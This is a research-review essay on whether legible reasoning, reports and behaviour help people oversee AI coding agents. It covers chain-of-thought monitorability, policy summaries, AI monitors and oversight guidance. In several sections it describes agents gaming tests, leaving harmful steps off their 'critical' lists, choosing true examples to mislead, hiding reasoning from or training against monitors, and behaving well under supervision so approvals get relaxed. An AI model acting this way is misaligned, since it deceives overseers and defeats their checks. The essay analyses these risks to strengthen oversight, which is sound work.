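An overseer who has confirmed that an answer is correct may still want to know why the model gave it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for this text to reflect the model's real reasons. The text must contain enough information to determine the answer, include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and have an effect on the answer.

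Researchers often test for omissions in a model's reasoning by planting a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases without planted hints where the reasoning left out important parts of a model's decision. It also cites work showing that a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give an argument for each answer.

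A model's reasoning may also make little difference to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at various points and made it answer immediately. If the model was already likely to give the same answer, the rest of the reasoning had little effect. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work out the answer from what remained, with and without seeing the question. If its two answers differed, the reasoning was too vague to follow without the question.

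They applied both tests to a small model before and after training it on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. After training, the reasoning mattered less on 19 kinds and was less self-contained on 17. On puzzles where the reasoning scored low on both tests, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Adding a reward for either property improved both without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples from a stronger model also helped. So when reasoning merely accompanies an answer, this seems to be partly due to how the model was trained, and developers may be able to change it.

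A reader can't easily tell which steps of a model's reasoning matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps both look like routine self-checks, but one had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its answer, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

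Only about 2% of steps in one model's solutions had a clear effect. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. The trained models reached about half of the best achievable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on solutions with correct answers. An overseer could therefore understand every sentence of a solution with a correct answer and still not know which steps mattered.

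In another test, the same researchers gave a model 100 stories about personal conflicts, with a cue that the author was not in the wrong. It agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The share of responses with even one influential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, which suggests that the cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. (A step with no measurable effect can still be necessary, as Du and colleagues point out, if the model would reliably have produced it anyway.)

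Models differ greatly in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. Task difficulty also matters. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions to easy problems contained influential steps, and a model can often solve such problems without writing anything down. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative on tasks that are hard for the model, which probably include many of the tasks that most need an overseer.

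A model's written reasoning may help a monitor catch misconduct even if it omits some of what influenced the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring this reasoning a promising but imperfect opportunity that might prove fragile, and evidence from 2026 supports the concern about fragility. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) treated models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out. It concluded that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.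 In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a similar decline in monitorability in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Penalizing a model for what a monitor reads can teach the model to hide it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that uses no monitor and instead rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, much as Persiani and Hellström rewarded an agent for making its policy easier to infer. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in other models. Because the reward concerns only the output, the method would not necessarily reveal an aim that the output doesn't yet show.

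### Should clear writing be a safety goal?

Coding agents often write badly for the people who supervise them. After a long session, an agent may report in jargon it made up along the way, use several names for the same thing, or explain a correction to an error the reader never saw. Its observer model has failed, because it writes as if the overseer had followed every step. Training may encourage this habit, since a grader that sees the whole run doesn't need the final message to make sense on its own.

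Better writing would let people follow more of the work themselves, and it would make misleading reports more informative. Suppose that one agent in twenty is deceptive. Deceptive agents mislead the overseer in 60% of their reports, and honest agents do so in 20%, because they write badly. If she discovers that a report misled her, the probability that the agent is deceptive is only

0.05 · 0.6 / (0.05 · 0.6 + 0.95 · 0.2) ≈ 0.14

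If better writing reduces the honest agents' rate to 2%, the same discovery raises the probability to 0.61, so she can no longer attribute most misleading reports to clumsiness. But she still has to discover that the report was misleading, and that may be harder if a deceptive agent writes well.

The main objection to making clarity a goal is that clarity also makes false answers persuasive. The effect of clarity on an overseer depends on how much it changes her response to correct reports and to wrong ones. In the invented figures below, half of the reports are wrong.

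| Kind of report | Correct reports she accepts | Wrong reports she accepts | Judgments she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Clearer, but errors harder to notice | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Clearer, with errors easier to notice | 90% | 20% | 85% |

An overseer would probably feel better informed by either kind of clear report, and someone who rated only the writing might score them equally. A developer can tell the two kinds apart by giving overseers a mix of correct and wrong reports and measuring how often they judge a report correctly, as Kirchner and colleagues did with solutions. The wrong reports should be as well written as the correct ones. A sneaky prover would be useful for writing them, but building one leaves the developer with a model that is skilled at convincing people of falsehoods. The developer also has to know which reports are wrong, which is hard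 when a report covers a month of an agent's work.

With that test in place, clear writing seems a reasonable goal for an agent's final reports, but it is a riskier goal for the reasoning that comes before them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look a certain way could make a model more likely to conceal its intentions. Using a separate translator avoids that pressure. The overseer would then have a report she can check and rougher notes that might include something missing from the report.

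It is also unclear whether a small verifier is the right reader to train for. A small verifier represents someone less able than the prover, but a coding agent's overseer may be an excellent programmer who has missed most of the session. The math problems in these experiments were self-contained, so the verifier never lacked context in that way. To prepare agents for such an overseer, the game would need a verifier that sees only the report and the finished code, and a sneaky agent that exploits whatever the verifier hasn't seen.

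## Does readable behavior help people supervise AI agents?

An overseer can understand a coding agent's report and still approve a patch that she should have rejected. Supervising an agent takes several abilities, and most experiments test only one of them. The overseer needs to recognize the agent's goal, such as repairing a bug. She needs to predict what the agent will do in a situation she hasn't seen, such as when a test requires a password that the agent doesn't have. She also needs to intervene at the right time, which means stopping the agent before it does damage and otherwise leaving it alone.

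Getting better at one of these doesn't guarantee getting better at the others, just as recognizing the robot's cup sooner didn't significantly speed up the tea orders. A more accurate belief also changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose that approving a fake repair is nine times as bad as rejecting a real one. The overseer should then approve a patch only if she believes the repair is real with a probability of at least 0.9. If a clearer agent raises that probability from 0.75 to 0.85, she still rejects the patch. If it raises it to 0.96, she approves. If the agent was pretending, her added confidence led her to approve a fake.

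### Which examples should an agent show?

A passenger in a self-driving car would like to know how it will behave in traffic she hasn't encountered yet. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied how a simulated car could teach people this by choosing which examples of its driving to show them. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and its acceleration. It always drove as well as possible by those weights, so it could choose only which of 21,216 traffic situations people saw it drive in.

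The observer model uses Bayes' rule, as the robot arm's did, but the observer infers weights instead of a destination. The program picked the situations that most raised the modeled observer's belief in the true weights. A perfect reasoner would need only one example, because any other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real people can't tell the best path from one that is nearly as good, so the researchers also modeled less exact observers. In the most successful of these models, the observer ruled out a set of weights only if its path would have looked clearly different on the road.

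After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations and picked which of four paths matched the car's style. Each answer's score was the participant's confidence, from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong. The analysis covers 161 of the 191 recruits because the rest failed an attention check. Examples chosen for the best inexact observer taught people more than the single example chosen for the perfect observer (p = 0.025). But a follow-up found no significant advantage over a random selection (p = 0.23), and the number of examples by itself made no difference.

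The results depended on whether the examples covered everything the car might do. People who saw it merge only ahead of other cars tended to conclude that it always merged ahead, and they did worse on tests of merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers included every kind of maneuver, the chosen examples beat the random ones (p = 0.049), though that result would probably not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

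Every example in this study was genuine. This means that whoever selects the examples can mislead an observer without falsifying anything, because the observer will assume they are typical. Suppose a coding agent has finished ten subtasks and shows its overseer three, all correct. Before seeing them, she thought it equally likely that the agent got nine right or only six. If she had drawn the three at random, the probability that all were correct would be 0.70 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, so her probability that the agent got nine right should rise from 0.50 to 0.81. If the agent picked them, it could have shown three correct ones in either case, so her probability should stay at 0.50.

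### Critical states

In many situations it hardly matters what an agent does. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it has to brake if the car in front does. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the best action is much better than a random one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

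Q is the expected total reward, as before. The maximum and the average run over the actions available in state s, and t is a threshold. The idea is to show people what the agent does in the states it treats as critical, so they can decide whether to use it and when to take over.

The first of two studies had 72 participants and used the video game Pong. The researchers built the sets of examples by hand so that each contained at most one kind of error. When an example showed the paddle making a wrong move, participants trusted it much less and were more willing to take control in some states. Other sets left out a state that should have been critical or included one that should not have been. These errors did not significantly lower trust, and there was only weak evidence that people took over more often (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who had seen only correct examples would still have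 taken control needlessly, in a state much like one the paddle had just handled well.

The second study compared two neural networks that had learned to drive in a simulator. The better one crashed about every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about every 640 and failed in a few simple situations that the better one could manage. Sixty people saw each network's driving in ten critical states, in randomly chosen states, or in a one-minute recording. They then looked at new situations and rated how likely they would be to take control. Only the group that had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse driver (p = 0.001).

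This is the closest any of these early studies comes to testing intervention, and the result is encouraging. But participants judged pictures and had time to think, and the main test compares the two drivers across all the critical situations together, so it is better evidence of which driver people would interrupt than of when they would interrupt. People who had seen critical states were less inclined to take over from either driver, so the method increased their trust in the worse one too.

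For a coding agent, a critical state might be the moment before it deletes a database or edits a test file. But Q comes from the agent. If editing a test isn't critical under that Q, the agent will leave it off its list, and the Pong results suggest that an overseer may not notice the omission. Huang and colleagues reason that the overseer should take over whenever she considers a state critical and the agent does not. To do that reliably, she would need to write down her own list before seeing the agent's.

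### Showing what an agent cannot do

An overseer may also need to step in because the agent is stuck. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, considered a robot that has grasped a cup too heavy for it to lift. Its hand can't move, so the planner moves the elbow, shoulder and base the way the hand would have moved. The elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup, and the robot looks as if it is straining.

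The researchers compared this motion with simply repeating the failing action, using five tasks and 120 people. After seeing the new motion, 95% of people picked the correct goal, compared with 60% after the repeated failure. The average rank of the correct cause among five candidates improved from 3.02 to 1.98. Goal recognition improved most for tasks such as pushing an immovable shelf, where it is hard to tell the robot's goal from a hand resting on the shelf.

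Participants also rated the straining robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although it was no more capable. Those ratings could be reasonable, since a partner who shows its limits is easier to work with. But participants never had to decide whether to help the robot or stop it, so the ratings don't show whether they would have decided well. The method also requires the robot to know that it has failed. A coding agent could do something similar by leaving its best attempt beside the test that still fails, but it wouldn't do this if it wrongly believed it had fixed the bug.

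### Summaries and updates

Researchers have since developed many kinds of policy summaries, which are samples of an agent's behavior that let people judge the agent without watching everything it does. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compare readers who generalize from a summary by inferring the agent's goals with readers who expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar situations. They found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that a summary can work better when it matches how its readers reason. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also proposes using an observer model, in this case an estimate of the user's beliefs, to choose demonstrations.

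People can choose between two agents more easily when they see where the agents disagree than when they see a summary of each. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, showed people situations in which two agents would act differently. This helped people identify the superior agent better than HIGHLIGHTS did, a standard method that summarizes each agent separately.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, applied this idea to a decision much like approving a patch. Their 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid game over five rounds. After each round, a program picked a new policy that fitted the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it. They knew that an update could make the agent worse. One group compared the old and new policies on the board where they had just made their corrections, while another saw the board on which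 the two policies' scores differed most. (The remaining groups saw a random board or only a notice.)

| Board on which people saw the two policies | Harmful updates judged correctly | Satisfaction with the explanation | Agreement that it showed how their feedback changed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one they had corrected | 42.0% | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| The one with the largest difference | 72.7% | 4.90 | 4.55 |

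An update counts as harmful if the agent did no better on average over 18 boards. People who saw the familiar board accepted more than half of the harmful updates, yet they were about as satisfied as the other group and felt better able to see what their corrections had done. They were partly right, because the familiar board did help them judge how the agent would do on that board. Choosing a display by asking overseers which one they prefer could easily lead to the worse one.

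The program had to know how to score both policies to find the most revealing board. With a coding agent, overseers are often unsure of the score. Someone who knew the scores could also use them to pick the board where a bad update looks best.

Participants had to accept or reject a change, which is closer to oversight than the tasks in many tests of summaries. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, tests written and video summaries by asking people which agent each one describes, so it measures recognition.

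A summary can also mislead unintentionally. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns about displays that show each agent's most likely plan side by side. Suppose two coding agents share a database file. In 20% of runs both edit it, in 40% only the first does, and in 40% only the second does. Each agent edits the file in 60% of runs, so the display would show both editing it, although both do so in only 20% of runs. In the paper's user study, people answered questions about coordination better with a summary that took account of how the agents work together.

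### What changes with language-model agents

No published study appears to have given a language-model coding agent a pragmatic observer model and tested whether people then supervise it better. People understood the RSA-based assistant's alerts well, but sending alerts was all it did. For now, we can only ask whether the models' assumptions hold for agents that write code and use tools, and all of those assumptions are harder to meet in long tasks.

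Robot experiments usually give the observer a short list of goals, but knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to supervise its coding. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong when an agent fixes a single bug. The agent may overlook that the fix must work with older versions, forget to update the tests, open a security hole, write code too convoluted to review, or remove an unrelated feature. An overseer who asks only whether the agent is repairing the bug or gaming the test will miss most of these problems, because an agent sincerely trying to fix the bug could cause any of them.

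A pragmatic observer must also know which alternatives the agent was aware of, as the experiments with cartoon animals showed. A coding agent may have dozens of tools, so its overseer may have to guess which ones it was aware of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work showing that agents sometimes call tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool returned. The agent's own list of alternatives may therefore also be wrong.

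Inverse planning assumes that the agent acts roughly rationally. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in a prompt's wording. Such lapses make every signal weaker evidence of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose that the coding agent chooses at random whether to add the second test in 30% of runs, and tries to be understood, as before, in the rest. A repairing agent then adds the test with probability 0.78 and a candid gaming agent with probability 0.18. Seeing the added test raises the overseer's belief that the agent is repairing to 0.81 instead of 0.96. With the threshold from the earlier example, she would now reject the patch.

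Clear behavior also helps an overseer only if she sees it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning, tool calls and exchanges with other components are long, scattered and produced faster than people can review them. If only one step would reveal that the agent is gaming the test, an overseer who reads one step in twenty at random will miss it 95% of the time. Planners for robot arms dealt with this problem by exaggerating the arm's motion only where the observer could see it, but this required knowing where she was looking.

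### Common ground

The remaining assumption is shared context. Communication researchers use the term *common ground* for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. People build it by checking that they have understood each other. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of two agents arranging a meeting. One writes, "Schedule it for 2 PM," and the other confirms. Each means 2 PM in its own time zone, so the meeting fails even though the conversation looked successful.

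İnan and colleagues argue that agents often act as though they and their users already understand each other. They want agents to treat asking a clarifying question as one of the actions they can plan, and to choose it when the likely benefit justifies the effort. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer needs the fix to work with older versions. If a wrong guess would waste an hour and a question would take her five minutes, the expected waste from not asking is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. At a 5% chance, the expected waste is only three minutes, so it should go ahead without asking.

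Legible action covers only part of what an overseer and an agent have to establish. Bansal and colleagues list five things a user needs to learn from an agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it achieved the goal. The robot arm's detour helps show what the arm is doing and what it is about to do. An overseer of a coding agent may care more about side effects, and displaying the agent's main goal can distract her from them.

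People can leave a great deal unsaid when they delegate work to other people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026) observe that a human subordinate learns an organization's values and unwritten commitments through training and working life, and that a manager can check this understanding in conversation. An AI agent has no such background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves afterward. They therefore propose that, before the agent starts, the person in charge write down rules, values and the conditions under which it should call her in, then revise them after looking at what it did. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, who can't approve each reply without losing the benefit of the agent.

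İnan and colleagues would object to trying to write everything down. People leave things vague because they can usually repair a misunderstanding easily, while instructions that try to anticipate every case take a lot of work and still fail in unexpected ones. The two proposals seem to suit different risks. An overseer should write a rule against deleting shared data, because the data may be gone by the time she notices a misunderstanding. It is easier to let the agent guess the name of a new function and correct it later.

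An agent might understand what its overseer meant and still fail to act on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Alex Kwon (2026) studied messages in which someone shares a finished project, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final message was identical in both cases, and only an earlier sentence showed which one the sender wanted. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish the two intentions. The probe was always correct in all six open models tested, even for wordings it had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. When the sender only implied the wish, for example by saying that the birdhouse was a birthday present, the probe was still right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-only classifier.

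Three of the six models nevertheless offered unwanted feedback to at least a third of the people who wanted recognition. In one of them, adding a direction related to the intention into the model's activations raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, though at that strength it could also override an explicit request for criticism. So a model may contain the information that an observer model needs without using it to choose its actions. The experiment covered a narrow intention in small and medium-sized models, and the larger ones mostly behaved well without help. It also tested models as listeners, whereas a legible agent must predict what others will infer from its actions.

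### What reviewers trust

In research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers took shortcuts to save time when reviewing coding agents' work. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code and struggled to find and fix even simple issues.

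Relying on an agent's plan and test results is sensible when the agent is competent and honest, but it fails when the agent games the test. Such an agent can present a plan to fix the bug and then deliver code that passes the test without fixing it. An agent that chooses its actions with this kind of observer in mind would learn to make its plans and test results look good, as the models trained on people's approval learned to do with their outputs.

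Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These studies concern chatbots, but an agent's report has the same features. None of this evidence measures how often reviewers approve bad work in practice.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on human reviewers. They extend Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more an automatic system does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they have to step in. An overseer who mostly approves good work stops examining it closely. Over time she may lose the skills she needs to notice mistakes, and a beginner may never acquire them. Developers can also use her approvals as training data, so her lapses can affect the next agent.

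Their position paper relies heavily on research about earlier automation and about people who write or reason with chatbots. That research makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't establish how quickly the overseers of coding agents lose their skills. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use are more mixed. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which could well be a better use of their time. But the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

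Legibility could direct an overseer's attention toward a harmful step or away from it. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, one of them harmful, and the overseer can examine 20 carefully. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of examining the harmful step. If an honest agent marks 20 steps as critical, and its list includes the harmful step four times in five, checking those steps raises her chance to 80%. An agent that wants to hide the step will leave it off the list, and an overseer who checks only the marked steps will then always miss it. If she spent half her checks on unmarked steps, she would still catch it only about 6% of the time.

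Clear signals may also make an overseer complacent. If the agent's purpose always seems obvious, she has less reason to ask what else might explain its behavior. Similarly, an agent that asks forty clarifying questions a day trains people to answer without thinking. The five minutes in the earlier calculation doesn't include this effect, so a question should carry a larger penalty when the overseer has already answered many others.

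Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and help overseers regain their understanding of what is happening. They want organizations to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognize fatigue, and keep their skills in practice. These measures seem sensible, but they would take up some of the time the agent saves. They don't depend on any particular theory of communication, though an observer model might help developers decide where to put the pauses by estimating where the overseer's beliefs are most likely to be wrong.

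### AI monitors as observers

Another AI system could monitor the agent. It doesn't get tired, it can read every step, and it can compare many more possible goals than a person can keep in mind. It might also follow the mathematics of inverse planning more closely than a person does. If it were built on the same language model as the agent, it could run copies of that model, tell some to repair the bug and others to game the test, and count how often each group adds a second test. Those counts would give it estimates of P(action | goal) for this kind of agent, which a person has to guess.

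But the agent would have the same advantage. If it runs on the same model as its monitor, it can predict how its behavior will look from how it would judge that behavior itself. The two may also overlook the same problems. The sneaky provers in the mathematics experiments found a verifier's mistakes by trial and error, and an agent that trains against a fixed monitor could do the same.

Most monitors send the sessions they flag to a human overseer, so her attention still matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the rest. The overseer gets about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. She has far less to review than 1,000 sessions, but about five in six alarms are false, and she may start to dismiss alarms. Now suppose the agents learn to avoid detection and the monitor catches only 30% of harmful sessions. She gets about 53 alarms,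 of which 3 are real, and she might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement in the agents.

She also depends on what the monitor shows her. If its summary includes only the steps that support its suspicion, she may draw a false conclusion from true examples, as the people who saw only one kind of merging did. The monitor's own behavior has to be legible to her too, and behavior that is clear to the monitor may not be clear to her. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, warn that messages between agents may drift beyond what people can understand, and that oversight work may pile up faster than people can intervene. They present these as failures to guard against, not as measured rates.

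### What developers should provide

International guidance on managing AI agents, which grew out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026, lists legibility among ten principles. It uses the word in the documentation sense, where an agent is auditable if somebody can reconstruct what it did and legible if people can understand what it did. Under the guidance, developers should build interfaces that explain the agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning instead of listing actions in an opaque log. For each stage, they should provide a coherent account that combines summaries of the plan, records of each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent followed its rules. The organizations that use the agent should decide which decisions are important enough to flag as they happen.

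This would address several of the problems above, because a flag at the right moment shows an overseer where to look, and a tool record lets her check the agent's account against something the agent didn't write. The guidance also acknowledges that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what influenced a model. But it explicitly leaves aside agents that work as built and effectively pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent could give a coherent account of each stage as part of a deception.

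A separate principle on human oversight allows developers to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable for honest agents and probably unavoidable as tasks get longer, but it is risky with a reward-seeking model like the late version of o3, which could behave well under supervision to get those requirements relaxed.

The legibility principle includes no test of whether the explanations work. A developer could supply every summary, record and flag in the guidance without knowing whether reviewers stop the agent when they should. To find out, the developer could plant known faults in some sessions and count how many the reviewers catch, how early they catch them, and how often they stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.
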